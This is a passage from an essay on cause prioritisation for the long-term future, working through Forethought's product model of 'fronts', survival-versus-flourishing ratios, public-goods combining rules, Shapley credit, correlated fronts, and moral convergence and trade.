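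An advantage that small disappears if she gets better at her work by specialising. If it takes two years to learn enough about a front to be useful, then in a forty-year career she could do 38 years of useful work on one front, or 30 years across five. Specialising gives her over a quarter more useful working time, before counting the skills and contacts she would build by staying in one field.

Spreading effort could still be better for other reasons. The note measures the budget in points of improvement rather than in hours or money, and it assumes that every point takes the same amount of resources. If the first few points on a front are easier to gain than later ones, even a fairly small group should divide its effort. One person will rarely use up the easy improvements on a front that matters to all of civilisation, but a large foundation or a government might.

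A community can make progress on every front without anyone working on all of them. If five groups each raise a different front from 0.5 to 0.6, the future reaches the same 0.0778. The fronts are *complements*, meaning that progress on one makes progress on the others more valuable. A group working alone adds 0.00625, but it adds 0.013 if the other four groups have already succeeded. The person choosing a career therefore has reason to welcome progress on other fronts and to look for one that others are neglecting, but not to divide her own time among all five.

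The main text of the essay makes a different claim, that an intervention which improves our prospects on many fronts at once is "particularly valuable". The argument about a fixed budget doesn't establish this. The better argument is that such an intervention doesn't have to divide its effect among the fronts. Raising one front from 0.5 to 0.52 adds 0.00125. If the same work raised all five fronts by 0.02, it would add 0.0068, more than five times as much. Forethought gives the example of putting responsible people in charge of important decisions, since they could do better on many issues at once. Whether she can find work like that depends on how the fronts are connected.

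### Survival and quality as two fronts

In Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), an essay on the basic case for better futures, MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell apply the product model to two fronts. *Surviving* (S) is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and *Flourishing* (F) is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such a loss. The expected value of the future is then roughly S × F.

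An event counts here as a failure to "survive" if it practically guarantees a future within 0.001 of zero, on the scale where a best feasible future is 1. This definition is meant to count disasters that leave someone or something alive, but almost nothing of value, as existential catastrophes. It can also make the border between S and F hard to draw. In the toy model with five fronts, about 18% of futures have V below 0.001, although nothing has gone wrong in them except ordinary failures of quality. If the events of this century made such a future inevitable, it would count against S rather than F.

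The notes in MacAskill's 2026 repost of *Supplement* set out the arithmetic behind the earlier ratios of 8 and 36 in favour of Flourishing, and it is easy to generalise:

ratio for an equal number of points = S / F

ratio for an equal percentage of the gap = S × (1 − F) / (F × (1 − S))

With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, as before, the first formula gives 8 and the second gives 0.72 / 0.02 = 36. The second ratio is larger because the gap in F is 0.9 and the gap in S is 0.2, so 1% of the gap in F is four and a half times as many points as 1% of the gap in S. The ratio would also be 36 if we compared closing each gap completely. Guaranteeing survival would raise the expected value from 0.08 to 0.1, whereas guaranteeing a best feasible future for the survivors would raise it from 0.08 to 0.8.

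Forethought gives a range of estimates that the authors consider reasonable. The table adds their main example in the second row.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Ratio for one point on each | Ratio for 1% of each gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 9,801 |

The authors lean towards the higher end. After allowing for their uncertainty, they say the shortfall in F is a problem about 100 times as large as the shortfall in S. They add that human extinction might lose less than it appears to if others would make good use of the resources humans would have used. Another species on Earth could later develop a civilisation, which they think is more likely than not if only humans died out, or aliens could settle our part of the universe.

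These ratios compare equal amounts of effort only if gaining a point, or closing 1% of the gap, takes the same effort on both fronts. The same effort might instead raise either number by 1% of its current level. S would then go from 0.8 to 0.808, or F from 0.1 to 0.101. Either change raises the expected value to 0.0808, so the ratio is 1. The product model alone therefore can't show which kind of work is better, because that depends on how far effort moves each front.

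The ratios also depend on treating F as a single front. Someone who works on digital minds is trying to improve only one aspect of the future. If F is still 0.1 overall and her front has an average score of 0.5, adding a point to her front raises F by 2%, from 0.1 to 0.102. That adds 0.0016 to the expected value, only 1.6 times as much as a point of survival. Closing 1% of the gap on her front is worth 4 times as much as closing 1% of the gap in survival, instead of 36 times.

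This makes the case for working on a single aspect of quality look weaker, but two adjustments strengthen it. First, her front receives only part of the effort that goes into improving the future, so her contribution makes a larger difference to it than to the field as a whole. Second, survival also has several fronts. If the 20% risk comes from four equal and independent dangers, and a person can work on only one, the ratio of 4 goes back up to about 17. The figures of 8 and 36 compare two broad causes, so they are a poor guide to the value of two particular jobs.

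### How far effort can move a front

The return on her work is how far she moves her own front multiplied by how much that movement is worth. Claim B is about how much it is worth. Forethought writes that if the case for work on Flourishing fails, it probably fails on tractability, that is, on whether anyone can move Flourishing very far.

The comparison uses three quantities from a framework that the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt formalised. *Scale* is the value of closing a given percentage of the gap. *Tractability* is how much of the gap closes when the resources for the problem grow by a given percentage. *Neglectedness* is the percentage by which one more unit increases those resources. The product of the three is the value of that extra unit.

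They guess that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on Surviving. Most people don't want to die, so there is a large hidden demand for protection from catastrophe. The US government values preventing one statistical death at about $10 million. At that price, a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the country would be worth over $1 trillion to Americans. Hardly anyone feels a comparable need to see distant galaxies put to good use.

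The difficulty of gaining support is another reason to think that Flourishing is hard to improve. An advocate for preventing a pandemic may only need to show people that the danger is real. Gaining support for digital minds may require persuading people to care about something they don't care about now, and the owners of those minds might lose money if the effort succeeded.

The fronts also require different kinds of action. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic or pay for research into sterilising air with ultraviolet light. Rights for digital minds and rules for settling space need laws, and often international agreements. Some of these questions will only become urgent later, so early work on them may turn out irrelevant, or progress too slowly to influence the decisions that matter.

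The authors guess that the lower tractability of Flourishing roughly cancels out its greater neglectedness. If they are right, and its scale is 100 times larger, one more unit of resources would do about 100 times as much good there. They conclude only that the two causes are at least roughly comparable. That caution is sensible, because they call tractability their least certain estimate, and a 100-fold error in it would remove the advantage.

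There is an argument that tractability can't be extremely low for most problems. Suppose that doubling the resources for a typical problem solves 10% of it, and each further doubling solves another 10%. For a problem ten times less tractable, each doubling solves only 1%, so solving 10% takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the original resources. For a problem ten times more tractable, a single doubling would solve it completely, and someone would probably have done that already. So problems that people can make any progress on usually differ in tractability by a factor of no more than about 100. But the argument doesn't cover problems that nobody can make progress on, which are the ones a sceptic has in mind.

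The authors are more impressed by the history of work on engineered pathogens and dangerous AI. Ten years ago both fields offered very few jobs or projects to fund, and the authors doubted much progress was possible. Research and new organisations have since given people many more ways to contribute. This is encouraging, but we should expect people to remember the fields that grew and forget the ones that didn't. A larger field also hasn't necessarily closed much of the gap.

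Some months before the series came out, Davidmanheim (2025) argued on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, that improving the quality of the long-term future is much harder than preventing extinction. Researchers already know the most likely causes of extinction and some ways to reduce them. But the futures that could follow survival are too many and varied to predict, there is little evidence about how to guide them, and an action that helps in some may do harm in others.

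This objection doesn't depend on the number of fronts. If her work is as likely to lower the score on her front as to raise it by the same amount, the expected change is zero, and so is her expected return. Her work could therefore be worthless even if Claim B is wrong.

In the discussion that followed, a commenter listed reforms that people had fought for deliberately, including the abolition of slavery, votes for women and the civil rights movement. Davidmanheim largely agreed but disputed how much such changes depended on public campaigns. These cases show that people can greatly improve how a society treats a group it has wronged without having to predict the distant future. They are weaker evidence on whether an improvement will last for thousands of years.

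Forethought responds to the problem of prediction by suggesting work on early decisions that could set precedents. The law on asteroid mining, for example, might influence how people later share out the resources of other star systems. For digital minds, such decisions would include the first laws about who may own them and what their owners may do. If those laws prove very hard to change, someone who helps write them might make much more progress on that front than someone who starts after habits of ownership have settled. She could also help lock in a mistake, so she would need good reasons to think her proposals are better than what lawmakers would otherwise choose.

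## Other ways the fronts could combine

Claim B, that effort on any single front returns little, depends on how the scores on the fronts combine into a value for the whole future. The product model is one possibility. Economists have worked out several others while studying *public goods*, which benefit everyone in a group no matter who pays for them.

### Four combining rules

The usual assumption about public goods is that contributions add up, as donations towards a village well do. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described two extreme alternatives in a 1983 paper. His correction to it, *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), gives the formula for the *weakest-link rule*, X = min(x₁, x₂, …), under which the community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides. If each household on a low island builds the stretch of sea wall by its own land, floods come in over the lowest stretch,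 however high the rest is. Under the *best-shot rule*, only the largest contribution counts. If several laboratories look for a cure for the same disease, patients will use the best cure, and the others add little.

The fronts of a great future could combine by any of these rules. Suppose the treatment of digital minds scores 0.1, four other fronts score 0.9 each, and someone can add 0.1 to one front. The table uses an average instead of a sum so that a perfect future still has a value of 1.

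| Rule | Value before | 0.1 added to the weakest front | 0.1 added to a strong front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link (minimum) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.073 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Best-shot (maximum) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

Under the weakest-link rule, an improvement for digital minds, the weak front, raises the value of the future by the full 0.1, and an improvement anywhere else adds nothing. The product model gives a milder version of this result, in which work on the weak front doubles the value and work on a strong one raises it by a ninth. With an average, people might as well work on whichever front is easiest to improve. The best-shot rule favors work on the strongest front, because only that front affects the value.

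Needing many things to go right can be a reason to focus. Work on digital minds, the weakest front, adds 0.1 under the weakest-link rule and 0.066 in the product model, but only 0.02 under the average. In the product model, putting the whole 0.1 improvement into digital minds gains over three times as much as adding 0.02 to each front, which raises the product only to 0.086. Dividing the improvement evenly would be better if all fronts started level.

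This advantage depends on knowing which front is the bottleneck. Someone who picked one of the five at random would have an expected gain of 0.02 under the weakest-link rule and 0.019 in the product model, about the same as under the average. But even a 60% chance of picking the weak front would raise her expected gain in the product model to 0.042, more than twice as much as from a random choice.

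She also has to be able to improve the weakest front. A front may score 0.1 because people have neglected it, or because everyone who tried to improve it has failed. In the product model, a point on the weak front is worth nine times as much as a point on a strong one, so she should work elsewhere if gaining that point takes more than nine times the effort. Under the weakest-link rule, a point elsewhere adds nothing, so she should stay with the weak front as long as she can improve it at all.

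Claim B is strongest under the weakest-link rule when the fronts are level. If all five score 0.5, raising one to 0.6 leaves the future at 0.5, because the future improves only when all five rise. The absolute and proportional returns are both zero, whereas the product model gives a proportional return of 20%.

If a different group looks after each front, the weakest-link rule makes it hard for any of them to start. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, show that contributors under this rule can settle at any common level, from zero up to the amount the least willing of them would prefer. Nobody gains by doing more than the rest, so a low level can persist even though everyone would be better off at a higher one. Cornes and Hartley add that experiments haven't supported the hope that people will reliably settle on the best level.

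However, the weakest-link rule also makes it harder to leave the work to others, because nobody else's contribution can replace one's own. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, using experiments where people contributed in turn. As theory predicts, people left the work to others least often under the weakest-link rule and most often under the best-shot rule. Contributing in turn may have helped, since later contributors could see what others had already done. Groups working on different fronts might likewise do more if they could see each other's progress.

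### One formula for all four

The four rules are closely related. Economists often use a formula called *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES), which covers the whole range between the minimum and the maximum. With N equally important fronts, it is

V = ((x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + x_N^ρ) / N)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) sets how well a high score on one front can make up for a low score on another. The lower ρ is, the closer V comes to the worst score.

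The *elasticity of substitution* is 1/(1 − ρ). It is zero when one front can't make up for another at all. It grows without limit as ρ rises towards 1, where a point on any front perfectly replaces a point on any other. "Constant" means the elasticity is the same whatever the scores are.

*Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* (Jones 2008) lists the main special cases. The table applies them to the example of one front at 0.1 and four at 0.9.

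| ρ | Rule | Value of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Towards −∞ | Minimum | 0.1 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.35 |
| Towards 0 | Geometric mean | 0.58 |
| 1 | Average | 0.74 |
| Towards +∞ | Maximum | 0.9 |

The geometric mean is the Nth root of the product, so for a given set of fronts it ranks futures in the same order as the product model, but the gaps between futures can be different. With a hundred fronts at 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.5, while the product is less than 10⁻³⁰. Raising one front to 0.6 adds 0.0009 to the geometric mean, almost as much as it would add to a plain average, but practically nothing to the product.

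So the return on one front vanishes in the product model because a low score on any one front can remove a large share of the total value by itself. Complementarity alone isn't enough to make it vanish. If one of five fronts scores 0.5 and the others are perfect, the product falls by half, but the geometric mean falls by only 13%. Someone who rejects claim B can therefore accept that the fronts multiply and still argue that a typical flaw removes much less than half of the value.

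Hirshleifer gives a simpler rule that lies between the sum and the minimum. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives the smaller ones more weight. If the lowest score gets half the weight and the other four share the rest equally, the example is worth 0.5. Adding 0.1 to the weakest front raises that value by 0.05, and adding 0.1 to a strong front raises it by 0.0125. Unlike in the product model, the return on a strong front doesn't shrink if the weakest one gets worse. This rule may suit someone who thinks that one terrible failure does a lot of harm but doesn't make friendship or art elsewhere less valuable.

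### The O-ring theory

The best-known product model in economics is from Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The name refers to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made its rubber seals, the O-rings, fail.

Kremer considers a firm whose product requires n tasks. A worker's quality, q, is the share of the product's full value that remains, on average, after she has done her task. The firm's expected output is

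y = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × q_n) × n × B

Here k is the firm's capital, and α sets how much extra capital helps. B is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if nobody made mistakes. A quality of 0.95 could mean that the worker always preserves 95% of the value, or that she does the task perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise ruins the product.

If a product requires ten tasks and each worker has a quality of 0.99, the product keeps about 90% of its value, but if each has a quality of 0.95, it keeps only about 60%. So small differences in skill can lead to large differences in output and wages, which Kremer thinks could partly explain the gap between rich and poor countries.

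Poor work at some tasks also discourages good work at others. Kremer gives an example in which the quality of both machine maintenance and accounting falls by half across the economy. Output falls by 75%, and so does the reward for better work at every other task. Workers at those other tasks then have less reason to improve their skills, which lowers output further.

The missing skills become especially valuable, but markets may still fail to provide them. Kremer mentions problems with police protection, electricity and transport, which a firm often can't solve by hiring better staff. Markets may also fail to provide what a great future needs. Whoever improves the legal position of digital minds can't charge everyone who benefits, so a bottleneck there could persist even if removing it would be worth a great deal.

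Kremer's model also predicts that firms will match high-quality workers with each other. Suppose two workers have a quality of 0.9, two have a quality of 0.5, and each product requires two tasks. Pairing workers of similar quality produces 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 units, while mixed pairs produce 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9. A firm with excellent staff loses the most from one careless worker, so it will pay the most for another excellent one. According to Kremer, this could help explain why secretaries at investment banks earn more than those at retail banks.

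This is compatible with the advice to work on the weakest front, because a worker can choose among many firms, whereas all the fronts belong to the same future. Within that future, if every front is equally easy to improve, she does the most good on the weakest one. The matching argument applies when she compares possible futures, because her work is worth most in those where the other fronts go well.

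In another version of the model, firms choose how many tasks their products require. Firms with less reliable workers do better with simple products, which offer fewer chances for a costly mistake. A society that often makes mistakes could similarly aim for a future that depends on getting fewer things right, for example by deciding never to create digital minds.

Kremer lists ten patterns in wages, firms and trade that fit his theory, and admits that each could have other causes. He also assumes that quantity can't replace quality within one production process, so two mediocre chefs can't do the work of one good chef. This assumption is reasonable for a restaurant kitchen but more controversial for the long-term future, since many people think that enough fairly good lives can be worth as much as a smaller number of excellent ones.

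### Weak links and the last bottleneck

Jones uses weak links to help explain why income per person is over 50 times higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. His example is a sock factory, which needs thread, knitting machines, electricity, trained workers, licences, protection from theft and a way to reach buyers. Instructions for making socks are of little use if the firm can't import the machines. Jones assumes that such inputs are even harder to replace than they are in the product model, with ρ below zero.

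Many of these inputs are *intermediate goods*, which firms buy from other firms and use up in production. If the electricity supply is poor, construction firms produce less, which makes it harder to build dams and reduces the electricity supply further. Intermediate goods make up about half the value of firms' output, so each loss causes another about half as large. The total loss is about twice the original (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …), and improvements spread in the same way.

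Even if improvements double as they spread, poor countries can't easily become rich. Jones argues that a single reform often fails because some other missing input still holds production back. But once a country has fixed everything else, fixing the last bottleneck can raise incomes enormously, which may help explain sudden periods of rapid growth. The earlier reforms may have seemed useless at the time, but the growth couldn't have happened without them.

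Jones uses a different rule for finished goods. Consumers can replace one product with another fairly easily, so national income depends heavily on the most productive industries. A future civilisation could also follow different rules at different levels. Each society may need good laws, wise leaders and sound moral beliefs all at once, while the civilisation's value could be the sum of the value of its societies. In that case, a person could accept the weakest-link rule for each society and still reject it for the civilisation as a whole.

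### Who gets the credit

When fronts are complements, it is hard to say how much of the result each person achieved. If two people's efforts are both necessary, removing either one eliminates the whole benefit. Each person can then claim credit for all of it, and their claims add up to twice the actual benefit.

The product model has a milder version of this problem. Suppose again that five groups each raise a different front from 0.5 to 0.6. Together they increase the value of the future by 0.0465. If any one group had done nothing, the gain would have been 0.013 smaller. If each group counts that difference as its contribution, the total is 0.065, or 39% too much. If each group instead counts what it would have achieved alone, the total is 0.031, or a third too little.

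Both ways of counting can mislead a funder. Suppose the money for each group could add 0.008 to the value of the future if spent elsewhere. No group is worth funding alone, because it would add only 0.00625. But all five together are worth funding, since they add 0.0465 and their money could add only 0.04 elsewhere. If each group's money could add 0.01 elsewhere instead, every group seems worth keeping as long as the other four continue, yet the funder would do more good by moving all the money, which would add 0.05.

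Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that charity evaluators make a similar mistake when they use the return on past donations to predict the return on the next one. Their example is a farmer who needs to move a lump of hardened magma that takes two people to lift. One worker alone achieves nothing, and if the farmer expects a second to achieve nothing too, she will never hire anyone.

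Côté and Steuwer call this reasoning "myopic marginalism". It works for mosquito nets, because one more net does about as much good as the one before. It fails for campaigns against harmful customs such as footbinding, which lasted a thousand years in China and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had stopped. The first families to give up such a custom suffer for it and change very little, but a later family can cause the custom to collapse.

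The *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory, is one way to divide the credit. We imagine the contributors arriving in every possible order, record how much each one adds on arrival, and average each one's additions. Whichever of the two people lifting the lump arrives first adds nothing and the other adds everything, so each gets half the credit. The five groups get 0.0093 each. The forum topic page *Shapley values* lists several advantages of this method, including that the shares always add up to the total and that equal contributors get equal credit.

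In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) argues that the Shapley value measures a person's impact better than asking what would have happened without them. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, so if either had never lived, the world would still have had it. Asking what would have happened without each man therefore implies that neither made a difference, while the Shapley value gives each half the credit.

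Sempere also considers two donors with $1,000 each. They could fund a joint project that produces 15 units of benefit but needs both donations, or each could instead fund a separate project that produces 10 units. If each expects the other to support the joint project, each will think that joining it adds 15 units and will choose it over the separate project. Together they then produce 15 units instead of 20. The Shapley value avoids this mistake because it gives each donor only 7.5 units of credit for the joint project.

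The Shapley value can also lead to the wrong choice. If Bob has already given his money to the joint project and can't get it back, Alice adds 15 units by completing it and only 10 by funding something else. If she compared her 7.5 units of credit with that 10, she would choose the worse option. Critics therefore argue that people should use the Shapley value to share credit, but make decisions by predicting more carefully how others will act. In *Shapley values II*, Sempere (2020) acknowledges that every way of dividing the credit has some drawback, and outlines an impossibility theorem to that effect, similar to a famous result about voting systems.

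Côté and Steuwer accept that the Shapley value solves their problem in principle. But using it requires knowing what every possible group of contributors would have achieved, and nobody knows in advance how many families must give up a custom before it collapses. They conclude that evaluators can't reliably compare campaigns against such customs with distributing mosquito nets, and that donors may support either.

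One reply is that a rough estimate of the tipping point may be enough. Suppose the tipping point is equally likely to be any number of families from 1 to 1,000. At the start of a campaign, each family it plans to persuade then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that ends the custom. The expected benefit of persuading a family is a thousandth of the benefit of ending the custom, minus the harm the family may suffer for stopping early. Côté and Steuwer are right that there will often be little evidence for such estimates. Footbinding, for example, existed only in China, so there were no earlier campaigns elsewhere to learn from. But they also accept that even unreliable estimates may reliably favour some programmes over others.

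The person working on digital minds can reason the same way. She can estimate her expected return from her own likely progress and how well things are likely to go on the other fronts, regardless of how people later divide the credit between her and those who protected political freedom.

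## When the fronts rise and fall together

So far, the toy model has treated the scores on the fronts as independent, which means a society that treats digital minds well is no more likely to do well on anything else. That is hard to believe, because a society that thinks carefully and listens to good arguments will probably make better decisions about how to treat digital minds, how to settle space, and how large the population should be.

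### How correlation changes the arithmetic

Suppose instead that all N fronts always share one score, U, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each front still averages 0.5. But V is now Uᴺ, and its average is

∫₀¹ uᴺ du = 1/(N + 1)

With five fronts, the expected value is 1/6 if they rise and fall together, more than five times the 1/32 for independent fronts. Forethought uses this result to argue that linking the fronts can greatly raise the expected value of the future without raising the average score on any of them.

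The reason is the same one that leads firms in Kremer's model to match good workers with each other. A high score adds the most value when the other scores are also high, so a low score does the least harm in a future that was already going badly.

| Five fronts | Independent | Identical |
|---|---|---|
| Average of V | 0.031 | 0.167 |
| Median of V | 0.009 | 0.031 |
| Chance that V exceeds 0.5 | 0.08% | 13% |
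| Chance that V is below 0.001 | 18% | 25% |

Nearly worthless futures become somewhat more common, but very good ones become over a hundred times more common. The gap between independent and identical fronts grows with the number of fronts. A hundred independent fronts give an average value below 10⁻³⁰, while a hundred identical ones give about 0.01. So Shulman's worry about extremely fragile futures applies only if there are many fronts and they fail separately.

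A weaker correlation between the fronts also raises the average of V. If there is a 20% chance that all five fronts share the same score and an 80% chance that they are independent, the average is 0.058, almost twice the figure for independent fronts.

These gains depend on the fronts' scores being multiplied together. If the value of the future were the average of the scores, correlation wouldn't change its expected value. Under the best-shot rule, where only the highest score counts, correlation would lower the expected value from 5/6 to 1/2, because the five fronts would amount to one attempt instead of five.

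Progress on one front may also hinder progress on another. Giving digital minds the vote might protect them but make it harder to preserve distinctively human values. If one front scores U and another always scores 1 − U, their product averages 1/6, compared with 1/4 if they were independent.

### The return on a single front

As before, someone who raises the score on digital minds by a small amount *d* adds *d* times the average product of the other four scores. That product averages 1/16 if the fronts are independent and 1/5 if they are identical, so her absolute return is more than three times as large when they are identical. Most of the gain comes from worlds where everything else has gone well, and those worlds are much more common when the fronts are identical.

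Her proportional return falls, though, because the future's expected value was already higher without her. An improvement of 0.01 raises that value by 2% when the fronts are independent and by 1.2% when they are identical.

The figure of 1/5 also assumes that she adds the same amount in every world, even where society already treats digital minds almost perfectly. Suppose instead that she closes a fixed share *c* of whatever gap remains. With identical fronts, her expected gain is then

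*c* × average of (1 − U) × U⁴ = *c* × (1/5 − 1/6) = *c*/30

Her front improves by *c*/2 on average, so she gets a fifteenth of each point of improvement, hardly more than the sixteenth she would get with independent fronts.

If each front can only succeed or fail, her work may make no difference. Suppose all five fronts succeed together or fail together, with equal probability. The future then has a 50% chance of being perfect, but whenever digital minds need her help, the other four fronts have failed too. Claim B, that effort on any single front returns little, would be true of her work even though a great future is quite likely.

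She therefore needs to know whether a society that did well on everything else might still fail digital minds without her. There is some reason to think it might. Forethought points out that much past moral progress came from mistreated groups who protested and organised for themselves. Chickens can't do this, and people could design digital minds that never complain. So a society might fix every injustice whose victims speak up and still overlook the others.

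Improving the common cause has a much larger effect. If someone could raise U by *d* in every world, each of the five fronts would add *d*/5, for a total gain of *d*. With a hundred fronts, each would add *d*/100, and the total would still be *d*. Claim B fails completely for this kind of work. But a cause that affects every front is probably harder to change than any one front, and many people with more power will be trying to push it in their own direction.

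### What could tie the fronts together

MacAskill lists two "cross-cutting" kinds of action. One is using AI to help people deliberate, and the other is giving power to responsible people.

For the first, Forethought suggests developing AI tools for fact-checking, forecasting and diplomacy sooner than companies otherwise would, and helping governments adopt them. An independent agency could rate AI models on whether they help users form accurate beliefs. Better advice might prevent a subtle mistake about digital minds as well as a war. AI could also do harm on many fronts at once, for example by making false claims sound convincing or giving a few people great powers of persuasion. Forethought guesses that society is more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much.

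Voters, investors and journalists can affect who makes the most important decisions. AI researchers can too, by choosing where to work, but they will lose most of this influence once AI can do their jobs.

How groups make decisions also matters. Under plurality voting, each voter names one candidate and can't say anything about the others. Researchers have proposed methods they consider far better, such as approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Major institutions have mostly ignored these methods, partly because a new method would change who holds power.

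A common cause can also make many things worse at once. A war or pandemic that killed billions of people but left survivors could destroy existing democracies. Forethought expects the culture afterwards to be less trusting and less open to new moral ideas, which would probably lower the scores on many fronts.

Great wealth might help by making people more generous. Most people get less from each extra dollar they spend on themselves, while each extra dollar given to a good cause may keep doing about as much good as the last. Suppose a person would rather give money away once she has spent $1 million on herself. With $2 million she would give away half, and with $1 billion she would give away 99.9%. If people become millions of times richer, even those with only a weak wish to do good could devote most of their resources to it.

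Today's billionaires are weak evidence against this. Forethought estimates that they own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away around $50 billion, or 6% of that income. Some selfish desires also have no limit, such as wanting to collect galaxies or to own more of them than a rival. And generous people can spend their money on the wrong things, so wealth will improve all the fronts together only if people's values are also good.

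### Moral convergence

If almost everyone came to want the right things, progress might follow on every front. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, this would require most people with power to reach an accurate moral view and be motivated to act on it. They would have to agree on which kinds of life are best and how to create them, not just that happiness is good.

They would also need to want whatever is best, even if it isn't what they now expect. Forethought compares this with two people who ask to see the manager of a shop. One is a friend of the manager and would lose interest if someone else had the job. The other has a complaint and wants to see the manager, whoever that is. Most people who want to improve the world are more like the friend, because they care about particular causes and wouldn't switch to a strange new one just because it was better.

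People already agree on a lot, including the value of health, wealth and freedom. But these are useful for almost any goal, so agreement about them may not last once people have plenty of each. Hedonists and their rivals, for example, will disagree much more once they can design new minds.

People also agree partly because disagreeing has bad consequences for them. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Another reason is that nobody has reflected for very long. Their views could diverge with more reflection, just as two people who set off from the same place will still be close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

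Another hopeful argument is that values have improved over the last few centuries and so may keep improving. But we judge the past by modern values, so the changes that led to those values will naturally look like improvements. The changes might also have come from something temporary, such as the needs of industrial economies or pressure to get along with trading partners. It also isn't clear that values are still converging. Forethought cites a study, which it hasn't checked, that found a growing gap over the last 40 years between Western countries and the rest of the world on issues such as divorce and homosexuality.

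*Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* makes a similar objection to philosophers who cite historical convergence to defend *moral realism*, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. It argues that their defence needs a genuine history of how moral views changed, not just a tendency to converge.

Forethought's main argument against expecting convergence is a dilemma. If moral realism is true, the correct view may seem very strange to most people. They might learn it and not care. Or, if believing a moral claim automatically motivates people, they might avoid learning the correct view to keep their present goals. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) adds that people who foresaw a change in their goals could commit their resources in advance, so that the change would not affect how those resources were used.

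If moral realism is false, nothing outside people's own values leads them to the same answer. Each person could still try to work out what she would want after ideal reflection, but people would start from different intuitions and disagree about how to reflect, including how far to trust a simple theory over a strong intuition. Even two committed utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best. Forethought suggests that it is naive to hope everyone will end up agreeing with you.

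AI advisers much wiser than any human might correct people's factual errors and bad reasoning. They wouldn't necessarily change anyone's goals, since people could choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do now.

The dilemma is a good reason to doubt that nearly everyone will agree, but it is weaker against easygoing moral views, which don't require people to agree so precisely. Convergence could also matter a great deal even if it is unlikely. If it has a 10% chance and would produce a future worth at least 0.5, it adds at least 0.05 to the expected value, which is more than the whole expected value of the toy model with five independent fronts.

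### Trade between people with different values

Forethought thinks a more likely route to a great future is for some people to reach the correct moral view and bargain with the rest. Those who reach it could be a small minority, though not fewer than about one in a million.

Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a few are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority had the Milky Way and the utilitarians had every other reachable galaxy, both groups would get almost everything they want. Groups can also share resources by creating something they both value. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create beings who are both blissful and wise.

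Digital minds could benefit from this kind of trade. Even if most people hardly care about them, the few who do could pay the others to treat digital minds better, and this might not cost much. Progress on each front would then require only some people who care about it and have something to trade, rather than a whole society that gets everything right.

Trade works less well when both sides want as many resources as possible for different purposes. Two groups who worship different gods may agree that worship matters most and still have little to offer each other. Either could probably make a better deal with an environmentalist. If the correct view is linear in resources, its supporters might therefore get little more than they could achieve with their own share.

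Forethought roughly guesses that altruists would be ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, altruists would make up about one in a hundred of the people competing for most of the galaxies, and not all of those altruists would hold the correct view.

Threats are a more serious problem. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob gives her what she wants. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer, and if he gives in, he has less to spend on things he thinks are good. People with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of their resources to threats, even if nobody ever carries one out.

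Carrying out even a few threats could ruin the future. Suppose carried-out threats use up 1% of all resources and the rest goes to the best possible purposes. If good and bad count equally, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If the bad things count a hundred times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than extinction.

Without such threats, Forethought expects trade to lead to a mostly-great future on every kind of moral view it considers except linear ones. If threats do occur, it is optimistic only about bounded views that count good and bad jointly and don't give bad things much extra weight. Existing laws against blackmail cover only some harmful threats, and Forethought isn't sure that people with very different values could agree on a law that stopped all of them.

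Forethought describes other obstacles, which it calls "blockers". If only a few people hold power, the correct view may have no supporters among them. A majority might ban something that only a minority values. Evolutionary pressures might shape the future without anyone choosing it, or false but catchy ideas might take over. People might also make permanent decisions before they have had time to reflect.

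In an earlier book, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, below 1% of what it could be. The arguments about convergence and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and further study of them lowered it to between 5% and 10%. These are personal judgements rather than calculations, but they show how much the answer can depend on whether people aim for a good future and bargain well.

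### Does convergence replace the fronts?

Convergence and trade also need several things to go right. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) gives a provisional list of what might put a society on course for a near-best future without having to know in advance what that future looks like. The first five items are useful for almost any goal:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technology
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
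- the ability to gain from trade
- very little risk of catastrophe

The other five help a society choose well. It should keep many possible futures open, encourage people to reflect on their values, and hold debates in which better arguments tend to win. It also needs ways of making decisions that help people achieve what they value, and enough stability to protect these arrangements.

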